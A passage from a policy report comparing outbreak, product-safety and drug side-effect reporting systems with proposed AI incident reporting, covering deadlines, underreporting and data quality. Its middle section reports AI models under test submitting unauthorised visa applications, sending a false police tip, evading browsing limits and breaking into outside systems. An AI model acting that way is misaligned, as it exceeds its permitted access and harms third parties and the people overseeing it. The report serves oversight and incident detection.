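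A gradual trend could have produced much of the result. Over the whole period, the daily rate of discovery rose by about 5.5 per cent a year. The midpoints of the periods before and after June 2007 are about nine and a half years apart, and growth of 5.5 per cent a year over that time gives a ratio of roughly 1.7, not far below 1.84. The annual figure would include any effect of the law, so the law may still have contributed, but a simple comparison of before and after can't separate its effect from the trend.

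Progress slowed in the years when the new rules were fully in force, which also counts against the law as the main cause. An earlier study that used the same method for 1996 to 2009 found annual improvements of 7.3 per cent for discovery and 6.2 per cent for public communication. When Kluberg and colleagues extended the period to 2014, the figures fell to 5.5 and 2.5 per cent.

There are still reasons to think the rules helped. The WHO's members adopted them in 2005, so some governments may have improved their surveillance before they had to. The confidence intervals for 2005 and 2007 overlap widely, so the exact date of the peak is uncertain. Very long delays also became rarer. Before the rules, an average of 2.5 outbreaks a year took more than 102 days to discover, and afterwards none did.

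The result for public communication is weaker evidence against deadlines than it seems, because Kluberg and colleagues measured when the news became public. The regulations set a deadline for notifying the WHO, which a government can do in confidence. Governments might have notified the WHO much faster after 2007 without the public hearing any sooner.

### Ebola, Covid-19 and the seven-day target

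Months can pass before a reporting deadline begins. *Strengthening Outbreak Detection in Africa to Achieve the 7-1-7 Global Framework* (Jean Louis, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the West African Ebola epidemic that started in 2013, the virus was identified three months after the first case. It also says that too little testing capacity and slow test results made the epidemic worse.

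Talwar and colleagues write that local delays in reporting the existence and extent of the Covid-19 outbreak held up the global response by several weeks. Governments must notify the WHO within 24 hours of determining that an event may be an international emergency. So if a hospital or city health office doesn't pass on what it knows, the national government can notify the WHO weeks after a doctor saw the first patients and still meet the deadline.

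The same deadline may also work better in some countries than in others. Talwar and colleagues cite research in which the time a country took to report outbreaks was associated with its commitment to the rule of law, its national income and its dependence on trade and tourism, but not with its type of regime.

The health organisation Resolve to Save Lives has proposed a 7-1-7 target, under which a country should detect a suspected outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the authorities and start investigating within one day of detection, and complete the essential early response within seven days of notification. The early response includes confirming cases, tracing contacts and informing the public.

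These performance targets have no legal force. The WHO included them in its 2023 guidance on reviewing how countries handled recent emergencies, and its African office adopted them in its strategy for 2022 to 2030. They show where a country lost time, including delays that a review of the legal deadline alone would miss. For example, if officials detect an outbreak on day 21, notify the ministry on day 22 and finish the early response on day 29, they have met the notification and response targets but missed the detection target by two weeks.

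Most of the outbreaks that Kluberg and colleagues studied would have missed the seven-day detection target. The median discovery time was 20 days, nearly three times the target, and only the Western Pacific had a median under seven days. The comparison is approximate because the two sources define discovery slightly differently.

A deadline does not fix the problems that keep some countries from meeting the detection target. Jean Louis and colleagues reviewed these problems in African countries and found weak laboratory networks, surveillance systems that don't share data, staff shortages and too little spending on digital systems. Talwar and colleagues report that officials from Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda named many of the same problems in their own countries, along with poor transport and communications.

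Some countries have become faster at detecting outbreaks by changing how they look for them. After a large outbreak of Lassa fever in 2018, Nigeria's disease control centre improved its routine case counts and began monitoring informal sources such as news reports and rumours. Jean Louis and colleagues credit these changes with helping the centre detect promptly that cases were rising and spreading to more states over the next two years. Kenya trained human and animal health investigators together and set up joint teams in more than 30 counties, which also led to faster detection. Both countries changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change helped most.

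Jean Louis and colleagues cite analyses of the Ebola epidemic which suggest that diagnosing 60 per cent of patients within one day of their first symptoms, instead of five, could have reduced the share of people infected from 80 per cent to almost zero. These estimates are hypothetical, and the true effect could have been much smaller, but they explain why the target puts so much weight on detection.

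### Deadlines for products and medicines

Safety Gate's deadlines start later than the outbreak network's, because the eight working days for sending and checking an alert begin only once an authority has acted against a product. Suppose an inspector buys a suspicious perfume, waits six weeks for laboratory results and then spends two weeks discussing them with the manufacturer before ordering a recall. Other countries could receive the alert nearly ten weeks after the inspector became suspicious, even though everyone met their deadlines.

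The 2021 evaluation criticised such delays, and the regulation that followed requires manufacturers to report a dangerous product immediately and an accident without undue delay. These duties start before any authority has acted, so they may speed up the part of the process that the working-day limits don't cover. But they don't set a deadline for the authority's decision.

For medicines, the strictest deadlines apply to companies. In the EU, a company must report a suspected serious side effect within 15 days of learning about it, and a non-serious one within 90 days. In the United States, companies have 15 calendar days to report side effects that are both serious and unexpected.

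These deadlines cover only the report to the regulator. The national centre then forwards it to VigiBase, perhaps as rarely as once a quarter. If a company takes the full 15 days and the national centre has just sent its quarterly batch, the report could reach the database about three and a half months after the company learned of the case. This is the longest wait the timetable allows, not a measured average.

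Such a wait is tolerable for many rare side effects, because analysts need several cases before they can see a pattern. It would be much less acceptable for a dangerous fault in an AI model that hospitals in many countries use every day.

### Deadlines in the AI laws

The AI laws mostly follow the form of these older deadlines, with a fixed number of days or hours and less time for the most serious events.

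| Regime | Usual deadline | Shorter or special deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 15 days after the provider becomes aware of a serious incident | 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (most powerful general-purpose models) | Without undue delay | Under the Code of Practice: 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
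| California, SB 53 | 15 days after the developer discovers a critical safety incident | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | 72 hours | None |
| White House demand of October 2026 | "Immediately" | None specified |

These deadlines give companies between one day and just over two weeks, but the starting point matters as much as the length. Under the Code of Practice, the time starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. In July 2026 OpenAI did not at first know that its own test was behind the attack on Hugging Face. If the breach qualified for the five-day limit, that period would have started only when OpenAI realized this, although its staff had seen agents going online without permission weeks earlier.

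A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident may even discourage it from looking. Searching its logs thoroughly creates more work and legal risk for the company, and if it never searches them, it will never discover anything it has to report and the deadline won't start.

The leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that notifying the government was "not optional" and that they would not tolerate delays, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). In their statement, they did not mention penalties or explain how the government would enforce the demand. They also left unclear whether notifying the government "immediately" means as soon as an engineer sees something odd or only after the company has confirmed what happened.

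None of these deadlines requires the authority to publish anything quickly. California keeps individual reports confidential. From 2027 its emergency office must produce an annual summary of anonymised, combined reports. A foreign authority that relied on the summary might learn of an incident a year late, and might not be able to tell which model caused it.

### Where the AI warnings of 2026 lost time

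The Anthropic visa-application incident is a good test of these deadlines because most of the dates are public. A State Department official told Curi and colleagues that a model under test submitted one application in May and 19 in August. Anthropic discovered the problem in late September, told the State Department on 8 October and published a report the next day.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the form as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour. The others were exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade a browsing tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says it briefed the White House and notified each agency, and that the cases had minimal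 real-world impact.

The report came quickly but left out important details. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public learned of the State Department's involvement from an official who spoke to reporters.

The Philadelphia police received a false homicide tip on 18 July, according to Wilson (2026), in *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*. Anthropic discovered it in late September and notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police were unlikely to notice the problem themselves because the tip was in their spam folder. Hoefer writes that the episode points to at least three "clocks", and they ran for very different lengths of time.

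An older case took even longer to come to light. In January 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a hacking test. The testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic found the incident only in August, according to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), and made it public on 9 September.

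The table gives a date range where the company has published only a month or "late September", which here means 21 to 30 September.

| Incident | Event to discovery | Discovery to notification | Notification to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa application, May | Roughly four to five months | One to two and a half weeks | One day |
| Visa applications, August | Three weeks to two months | One to two and a half weeks | One day |
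| False tip to Philadelphia police, July | Nine to eleven weeks | One to two and a half weeks | Two days |
| Unauthorised access during a test, January | Six to eight months | Not public | Not public; at most six weeks from discovery to publication |

Discovery took longest in all four rows. A stricter deadline would have made little difference to the Philadelphia police, who waited 81 days in total. Anthropic probably told them within the 15 days that California allows, though the state's law probably would not have applied because nobody was injured. If New York's 72-hour limit had covered the tip and Anthropic had met it, the police would have heard 4 to 13 days sooner, but they would still have waited at least 68 days.

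These cases all come from one company that chose to publish its dates, so they may not be typical. OpenAI investigated the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal internally for a month before it told the Australian government. A binding deadline of 15 days would have halved that wait, and one of 72 hours would have removed most of it. Deadlines help most in cases like this, when a company already knows what happened and is waiting until it can give a full account.

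A company that has to report within days can't be expected to have finished its investigation, so the Code of Practice lets companies send a short first report and add to it later, much as Safety Gate does with incomplete files.

Acting quickly can also mean missing incidents. Anthropic relied on AI agents for its first search for break-ins because it had about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests to check and wanted to disclose its findings soon. The agents found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which the model had also had internet access. Staff came across that set, which contained the January incident, in August while gathering material for METR.

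Anthropic then ran a much wider search, scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagging 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others as serious. The visa applications came to light later in September. Anthropic considers them significantly less severe than the break-ins, which may be why the wider search did not turn them up, though the company has not said so.

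A reporting deadline can't help a company find its own incident sooner, but these searches suggest it could give other companies an earlier reason to check for the same problem. Anthropic began reviewing its 141,000 test runs only after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). OpenAI named its models as the source on 21 July, and Anthropic published its first three incidents nine days later. If OpenAI had said nothing until its technical report on 26 August, Anthropic might have started looking five weeks later.

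## How much goes unreported, and what gets people to report

A deadline can only speed up reports that people send, and most drug side effects never reach a reporting system. Researchers have spent decades estimating how many go unreported and testing ways to get more people to report them.

### Counting the missing reports

Calculating an underreporting rate requires a count of cases that doesn't depend on the reports. Researchers might get this count by going through the records of every patient on a ward or by following up everyone who took a particular drug.

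Hazell and Shakir, in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated how many side effects go unreported. The median was 94 per cent, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 per cent. Doctors often failed to report serious reactions too. In 19 studies that looked for a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, a median of 85 per cent of cases went unreported.

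All these studies are at least 20 years old and their methods varied widely, but nobody seems to have replaced the figure. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) still cites earlier estimates that people report only 6 to 10 per cent of side effects.

Reporting rates vary widely by reaction and place. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which the national programme had received reports of only 4 per cent of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6 per cent of severe skin reactions. Another Australian study found reports for 47.5 per cent of patients with anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction.

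A regulator therefore can't correct for underreporting with a single multiplier. If 94 per cent of events go unreported, the true number is about 17 times the number of reports. The right multiplier was 1.4 for the Australian skin reactions and 25 for the Canadian ones.

*Empirical estimation of under-reporting* (2017) used a different method on the US drug database. It divided the number of reports by the estimated number of people who used each drug, then compared the result with the rate expected from drug labels and published research. Most combinations of drug and side effect were significantly underreported, but for statins, which lower cholesterol, the share of cases reported ranged from about 0.01 to 44 per cent.

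Reporting also differs greatly between countries. The WHO's African region has more people than its region of the Americas, but the Americas have supplied about 27 times as many reports to VigiBase, excluding reports on Covid-19 vaccines. Panajotovikj and Mestres put the share from the South-East Asia region, which includes India, at 4.1 per cent. Some of the difference must come from how many medicines people take and how easily they can see a doctor, rather than from underreporting.

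A country's reporting rate can change quickly. Ghana received 13 reports of adverse drug reactions per million people in 2012 and 126 per million in 2018, according to *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023). Well-established programmes receive about 200 or more. It is very unlikely that medicines in Ghana became ten times as dangerous in six years, but people often read rising counts of AI incidents as a sign that AI is becoming more dangerous.

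### Why the reports are still useful

Analysts can still find signals in such incomplete data because the proportional reporting ratio compares reports only with other reports:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports of the effect for the drug being studied, and b is the number of reports of that drug's other effects. The numbers c and d are the same two counts for all other drugs combined.

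Suppose 1,000 people have a side effect from a new drug, and 100 of them have liver injuries. Among 100,000 people with side effects from other drugs, 1,000 have liver injuries. The table shows what analysts would see under four patterns of reporting.

| What people report | Liver injuries among reports on the new drug | Liver injuries among reports on other drugs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 of 100,000 (1%) | 10 |
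| 6% of everything | 6 of 60 (10%) | 60 of 6,000 (1%) | 10 |
| 30% of the new drug's liver injuries after publicity, 6% of everything else | 30 of 84 (36%) | 60 of 6,000 (1%) | About 36 |
| 1% of the new drug's liver injuries, 6% of everything else | 1 of 55 (1.8%) | 60 of 6,000 (1%) | 1.8 |

Losing 94 per cent of all reports leaves the ratio at 10, because the loss affects both sides equally, but uneven reporting changes it. If publicity makes doctors report more of the new drug's liver injuries, the ratio rises to about 36, although the drug is no more dangerous. If doctors think these injuries are too familiar to be worth reporting, the ratio falls to 1.8, which almost hides the danger.

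Even when underreporting is uniform, it delays detection. Panajotovikj and Mestres require at least five reports for a signal. If doctors report 6 per cent of cases, about 83 patients on average will have been injured by the time the fifth report arrives.

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, tested the ratio on 15 drugs that were new to the British market and had the most reports. It produced 481 signals. Of these, 70 per cent were known side effects, 13 per cent were probably due to the patients' illnesses, and 17 per cent, or about 80, needed further investigation. The method found many known side effects without prior information about them, which is encouraging, but the test did not measure how many real side effects it missed.

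According to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024), the ratio works best for rare, serious events that drugs often cause, but it always produces some false alarms.

The antipsychotic drug sertindole shows how hard it can be to interpret a high ratio. In Britain, deaths that suggested a heart rhythm problem made up almost ten times as large a share of reports for sertindole as of reports for similar drugs, and it was then suspended in November 1998. But in studies that had followed patients directly, Moore, Hall and colleagues (2003) found death rates about the same as for other antipsychotics (*Biases affecting the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) in spontaneous reports pharmacovigilance databases*). Doctors had been two to three times as likely to report a cardiac death as any other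 death. European regulators lifted the suspension in October 2001.

*Safety of sertindole versus risperidone in schizophrenia* (2010), a later randomised trial of 9,858 patients, found 64 deaths on sertindole and 61 on risperidone. However, the German drug bulletin arznei-telegramm reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counted 13 sudden deaths on sertindole in that trial and 3 on risperidone. The original signal may therefore have been partly right, even if selective reporting exaggerated it.

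Publicity distorts the reports in some cases but not others. France's national database held no cases of heart valve disease linked to pergolide, a drug for Parkinson's disease, before a safety alert and 63 afterwards. But *Existence of Notoriety Bias in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Database* examined 31 drugs with FDA alerts or label changes, and reports rose for only 11 of them. The alerts had no significant overall effect on the ratio.

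### Why doctors and patients don't report

García-Abeijon and colleagues reviewed 65 studies of why health professionals fail to report side effects. For each reason, the table shows the share of studies that found it and the average share of respondents in those studies who gave it.

| Reason | Share of studies | Average share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what, how or where to report, or thinking that only serious effects count | 86.2% | 37.8% |
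| Lack of time or interest, extra work, forgetting | 84.6% | 33.3% |
| Belief that drugs on the market are already known to be safe | 46.2% | 28.6% |
| Fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion | 44.6% | 26.9% |
| Belief that nobody can be sure the drug was the cause | 33.8% | 34.4% |
| No form at hand | 33.8% | 37.4% |
| Fear of a lawsuit | 29.2% | 19.5% |
| Belief that reporting is someone else's job | 18.5% | 20.9% |
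| No feedback on earlier reports | 9.2% | 29.4% |

Some clinicians don't report because they fear a lawsuit, but many more don't know what to report or don't have the time. These figures come from surveys, so they depend on people knowing and admitting why they didn't report. The team had done a similar review in 2009 and found little change since.

Patients give similar reasons, although researchers have studied them much less. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) found only 13 studies. In ten of them, patients did not recognise a side effect, did not know they could report it or did not know how. Other patients thought reporting was their doctor's job. In the three studies that found a link with education, better-educated patients were more likely to report.

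Staff and customers who see AI systems fail probably have many of the same reasons for not reporting it. A pharmacist who catches an AI agent confusing two medicines may correct the prescription and move on. They may not know whether the model, the hospital's software or a colleague's instruction caused the mistake, and may assume the developer has already heard about it. Companies and governments have further reasons to stay silent, including legal liability. Even if a reporting network removed those, it would still have to persuade busy people to fill in a form.

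### What gets people to report

Training has the best evidence for increasing reporting. Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Health professionals who received a training session, a reminder card and a report form sent about three times as many reports as colleagues who did not (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 5.9). Reports on new drugs rose almost ninefold, and these reports are especially useful because regulators know least about new drugs.

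Shalviri and colleagues rated this evidence as low-certainty. Even if the effect is real, tripling a 6 per cent reporting rate would still leave 82 per cent of cases unreported. But the fifth report of a new liver injury would arrive after about 28 cases instead of 83, so a modest improvement could protect many patients.

The effect of training on reporting tends to fade. *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance* (Cervantes-Arellano, Castelán-Martínez and colleagues, 2024) combined five randomised trials, four in Portugal and one in Spain. Four months after a workshop, participants' odds of reporting were 17 times those of the comparison group, falling to 4 times after eight months and 3.1 times after 16 months. Programmes that combined group sessions with written material did not show the same steady decline, but those estimates were very uncertain.

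Gains from hospital programmes elsewhere have also faded. *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting* describes a trial in which staff at one hospital received posters, lectures, online lessons and reminders. They sent 74 times as many reports as staff at two comparison hospitals, but the number fell as the study went on. Only one hospital received the programme, so something else unusual about that hospital may explain some or all of the difference. At a children's hospital described in *The Role of an Interventional Program for Improving Pharmacovigilance*, reporting had returned to its starting level after a year.

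Easier forms may help too. In one study reviewed by Shalviri and colleagues, adding questions about side effects to the standard patient discharge form roughly doubled the number of reports. Li, Zaidi and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of interventions to improve adverse drug reaction reporting by healthcare professionals*, describe software that offered to send a report whenever a doctor recorded stopping a drug because of a side effect. Each report took 53 seconds on average, and reporting rose 35-fold. Li and colleagues judged that study to be at high risk of bias, and the other electronic tools with published results raised reporting 1.45- to 5.4-fold.

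The evidence is too weak to show whether payment increases reporting. Shalviri and colleagues found studies that mixed incentives with fines, training and reminders, and one approach that combined payment with government regulation. They could not tell whether either combination increased reporting. These studies also cannot show what a legal duty achieves by itself.

Letting patients report side effects directly has increased the number of reports, though perhaps not the number of important ones. EU legislation has given patients this right since 2012. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* notes that the growth in the EU database since then seems to have come mainly from reports of non-serious side effects by people who are not health professionals. These reports can still be useful, because patients describe the impact on their daily lives in more detail than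 doctors do.

Costa and colleagues write that direct reports from patients made up only 9 per cent of the total in 2014. Yet Panajotovikj and Mestres found that consumers were the source of 41.2 per cent of the reports in VigiBase by the end of 2025, again leaving out Covid-19 vaccines. The second figure may include reports that drug companies filed after consumers complained to them.

None of the studies that Shalviri and colleagues reviewed counted false reports, so a programme that tripled the number of reports could also have added many false ones for analysts to sort out. An AI incident network that made reporting very easy would face the same risk.

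Still, the kind of software that Li and colleagues describe looks promising for reporting AI incidents. If a pharmacist overrides an AI agent's prescription, the hospital's system could ask whether the agent made a mistake and attach the relevant log. The pharmacist would not need to find a form or write down the model's version. A company could then measure underreporting by checking a sample of the agent's work. If reviewers found 50 errors in 10,000 prescriptions and staff had reported 4 of them, the underreporting rate would be 92 per cent.

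### What a count of AI incidents can show

Underreporting is only part of the problem for AI, because outsiders usually don't know how much people use a system either. The number of incidents in a public database depends on three things:

Recorded incidents = uses × harm per use × share reported

If people use a system a million times and it causes harm once in every 10,000 uses, there will be 100 cases of harm. If 5 per cent of those cases reach the database, it will have five records. If it has ten records the next year, people may have used the system twice as much, the system may have become twice as dangerous, or journalists may have written about it twice as often.

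A count of incident reports can still show that a type of harm has happened, and once editors have removed duplicates and errors, it gives a minimum number of cases. By itself, it can't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous or which company's model is safer. A popular, well-known model could easily have the most records and the lowest rate of harm.

Self-driving cars in California are a rare case where a public database can be compared with official reports. Companies testing them must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days or face penalties, and must report each year how far their cars drove. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. Each month, the database recorded 0 to 4 incidents, while the department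 recorded up to 22 collisions.

The database's counts barely rose and fell with the official ones, which suggests that the share of collisions it missed wasn't steady. The correlation was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, although the department received at least one collision report every month. With so few records, chance could explain some of the mismatch, and many minor collisions would never make the news. But anyone relying on the database alone would have had a poor idea of when collisions were becoming more common.

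The comparison also suggests that a legal duty to report can produce far more reports than press coverage does when the duty applies to a few known companies and the event to report is clearly defined. It does not show what share of collisions the official reports cover, because Abraham and colleagues had no independent count of collisions.

Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat, while the number per million miles, based on California's mileage figures, fell. Abraham and colleagues conclude that more driving, rather than more dangerous cars, explains the counts. The decline in the rate was not statistically significant, so the evidence for their conclusion is weaker than they suggest.

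### Two proposals for reading the counts

Abraham and colleagues want panels of experts to judge which of six phases a type of incident has reached, as health agencies do in an epidemic. The phases are no known cases, rare cases, rapid growth, common and uncontrolled harm, common but partly controlled harm, and harm that is rare because controls work. The experts would use incident counts and what they know about where and how people use the technology.

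Working from the database alone, the paper's statistical model assigned the same phase as the official data in 15 per cent of months, little better than the 10 per cent or so expected by chance. The researchers then read the incident reports and picked out dates when Waymo and Cruise, two self-driving car companies, had started or stopped operating in California. Two of these dates matched important changes in the official data. This is weak evidence for expert panels, because the researchers had already analysed the official data when they chose the dates.

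*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking a much narrower question and then estimating harm and use separately. The question must specify who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. The answers place each type of harm in one of four groups, or in a fifth, "unclassifiable", if the evidence is too weak.

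| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| Use rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Use falling | Concentrating | Receding |

They applied this to conversations in which people in the United States sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a reply as harmful if it encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. They estimated that 2.4 million of 4 million such conversations in 2024 included harmful replies, compared with 4 million of 12 million in 2025. The number of harmful replies rose by about two thirds, but their share of conversations fell from 60 to 33 per cent, so the trend counts as "mitigating".

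The AI Incident Database contained only 14 matching entries for the two years. Many people would never tell a journalist about such a conversation, and most would have no reason to think of it as an incident. Surveys and company data can measure such harms much better than individual reports.

The estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues took the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning, which OpenAI published in October 2025, and applied it to both years and every chatbot. They took the rate of harmful replies from OpenAI's results on "challenging" conversations, which probably makes the totals too high. After allowing for uncertainty, their model gave a 59 per cent chance that the trend was mitigating, a 10 per cent chance that it was escalating and a 32 per cent chance that it was unclear.

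The method did worse with deliberate misuse. It could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers do not report how often they try and fail.

The two papers are not fully independent, because they share three authors, including Sean McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database. Both say that incident counts need to be read alongside a measure of how much the systems are used. Companies mostly keep that information private, but California requires them to report it for self-driving cars.

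### Whether pooling works for few and varied incidents

The ratio can work with far fewer reports than VigiBase has, though small numbers make each result less certain. Cutroneo and colleagues describe analyses of databases with as few as 500 reports, and the AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025.

Suppose an AI network had 1,200 reports, of which 100 concerned one model. If 6 of those 100 described the model confusing two medicines, and only 11 of the other 1,100 described the same mistake, the ratio would be 6 (6% divided by 1%), which would be a good reason to investigate. But if the six hospitals that filed those 6 reports had put them under "wrong prescription", "hallucination", "software error" and three other headings, no category would contain more than one of them, and a comparison by category would miss the pattern.

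AI models also change much faster than medicines. A medicine contains the same drug today as it did ten years ago, so old reports remain relevant. A developer may replace a model within months, and the same product may run on several models. If analysts grouped versions together, they could miss a fault in one of them, but if they separated them, they could have too few reports on each.

The ratio also misses faults that all products share, because it finds problems that are unusual for one product. More reports would not fix this. If every chatbot encouraged users' delusions equally often, the ratio for each would be 1, however many people were harmed. Regulators would need a measure of harm per use to notice such a fault.

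For now, an AI network would gain more from having people read and match reports than from calculating ratios. If a hospital in Singapore and another in Kenya both reported that the same model had confused the same two medicines, an analyst could ask the developer to test it on other medicines with similar names without waiting for more reports.

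## Whether the receiving country can act on a report

A warning can arrive quickly and still be of little use to the country that receives it. Before officials can act, they have to know which product caused the problem, whether anyone in their country uses it and what would make it safe. Researchers have measured how often drug reports and product alerts contain such details, but they know much less about what countries do with the information.

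### How complete drug reports are

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre scores each report in VigiBase, the WHO's drug database, for completeness. The score, which Bergvall, Norén and Lindquist set out in *vigiGrade*, covers ten items that help analysts judge whether a drug caused a reaction. It starts at 1 and falls with each missing item.

| Missing item | Multiply the score by |
|---|---|
| Time to onset (from taking the drug to the reaction) | 0.5 |
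| Patient's age, patient's sex, outcome of the reaction, reason for taking the drug (the "indication") | 0.7 for each |
| Dose, country, reporter's profession, type of report, written comments | 0.9 for each |

Suppose a doctor reports that a patient's liver failed after she took a new drug, but leaves out when she started taking it, her age and the dose. The report scores 1 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.315. If the doctor later supplies the start date, the score doubles to 0.63, and adding the patient's age raises it to 0.9. The centre considers a report well documented if it scores above 0.8. A report can therefore qualify with two of the least important items missing, which gives 0.81, but only if it includes everything else.

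Time to onset counts most because an analyst who doesn't know when the patient started the drug can't rule out that the illness came first. A rough answer lowers the score less than a missing one. For example, giving only the patient's age group lowers the score by 10 per cent, instead of the 30 per cent for leaving age out.

Most reports fall far short of 0.8. Bergvall and colleagues classed only 13 per cent of the reports from 2007 to 2012 as well documented (cited in Matlala, Lubbe and Steyn, 2023, *The completeness of adverse drug reaction reports in South Africa*). Panajotovikj and Mestres found a mean score of 0.35 for reports from before 2015 and 0.38 for later ones. The median for the later reports was 0.35, the score of a report that lacks only the time to onset and the patient's age.

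Even that small improvement is uncertain, because Bergvall and colleagues had earlier calculated an average of 0.45. The best reports do seem to be getting better, since the score needed to be in the top quarter rose from 0.48 before 2015 to 0.62 in 2025.

Studies of single countries give similar results. Matlala and colleagues examined 8,438 South African reports from 2017 and found that 11.3 per cent were well documented. Reports from consumers were almost as complete as those from doctors. The date the patient started the drug was missing for 53 per cent of suspected drug-reaction pairs, but the date of the reaction was missing for only 5 per cent. People usually notice when harm appears, but they more easily forget when the exposure started or never write it down.

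*Vigi4Eudra-score* (Christ, Dubrall and colleagues, 2026) adapts the score to the EU's drug database. German reports from the last quarter of 2021 had a mean score of 0.41, and 10.1 per cent of them were well documented. Among reports of anaphylaxis, 30.4 per cent were. Anaphylaxis usually follows quickly after a dose, which may make the time to onset easier to record.

Dedefo, Kassie and colleagues (2025), in *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases*, used a simpler test on about 290,000 reports on diabetes medicines. They found that 30 per cent of reports in Canada and the United States had an entry in every field they examined, compared with 40 per cent in Britain and 51 per cent in Denmark. The public databases contain different fields, so these figures can't be used to rank the countries.

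Incomplete reports are still useful because the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's analysts can combine many weak reports and ask the national centre for more information. But the gaps make individual cases harder to judge. Christ and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that reports with at least a possible causal link had higher scores than reports that assessors could not judge. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre also counts informative reports when it ranks possible signals for review.

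The score measures only whether an entry exists, not whether it is right. A report that names the wrong drug can score 1. Written comments get the same credit whether they contain the patient's whole medical history or a single sentence.

### Common formats and duplicate reports

Complete reports are still hard to compare if each country records them differently. E2B, an international standard, sets out the fields of an electronic report and gives each one a number, such as D.5 for the patient's sex. MedDRA, an international dictionary, does the same for medical terms. One doctor may write "heart attack" and another "myocardial infarction", but MedDRA groups both under the same entry, so an analyst who searches for one finds the other.

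The drug network allows more than one reporting format, which makes it easier for countries with old software to take part. *Data-Driven Identification of Factors That Influence the Quality of Adverse Event Reports* notes that the network's database, VigiBase, accepts two versions of E2B as well as its own older format.

A standard field doesn't guarantee a useful answer. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that the share of VigiBase reports with an entry for the indication rose from 51.2 per cent before 2015 to 68.9 per cent afterwards. But the share that gave it as "product used for unknown indication" also rose, from 11.1 to 21.6 per cent. Excluding those entries leaves less than half of the apparent gain. If an AI incident form made the model version compulsory, some reporters would probably write "unknown" or guess.

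Shared formats also help analysts find duplicates. A doctor and a patient may report the same case, or a national centre may fail to link a follow-up report to the first one. Several companies may find the same case in a medical journal and each report it. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) warns that duplicates can distort statistical analysis and mislead the people who read the cases. Five reports can be enough for a statistical signal, so a single duplicate could produce a signal from only four cases.

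According to *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases*, 2.5 per cent of VigiBase reports from 2000 to 2010 were duplicates. The share was higher for deaths (5 per cent) and for cases taken from published literature (11 per cent). Only half of the reports contained enough information to check for duplication. Panajotovikj and Mestres used a different method on the whole database and removed about 7 per cent of reports as duplicates.

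Barrett and colleagues, who work at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, developed a method for finding duplicate reports by scoring how similar pairs of reports are. Two reports that name the same rare drug get more points than two that name paracetamol, and conflicting details lower the score. When they tested it on medicines other than vaccines, 54 per cent of the pairs it flagged were real duplicates, compared with 41 per cent for an older method. It found between 40 and 86 per cent of known duplicates, depending on the test set, while the older method found 24 to 53 per cent.

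Nearly half of the flagged pairs were different cases that looked alike, even after more than a decade of work on the problem. Barrett and colleagues add that limits on data sharing make the problem worse, because some reports contain too little information to compare. The older method also used patients' initials, which VigiBase no longer holds.

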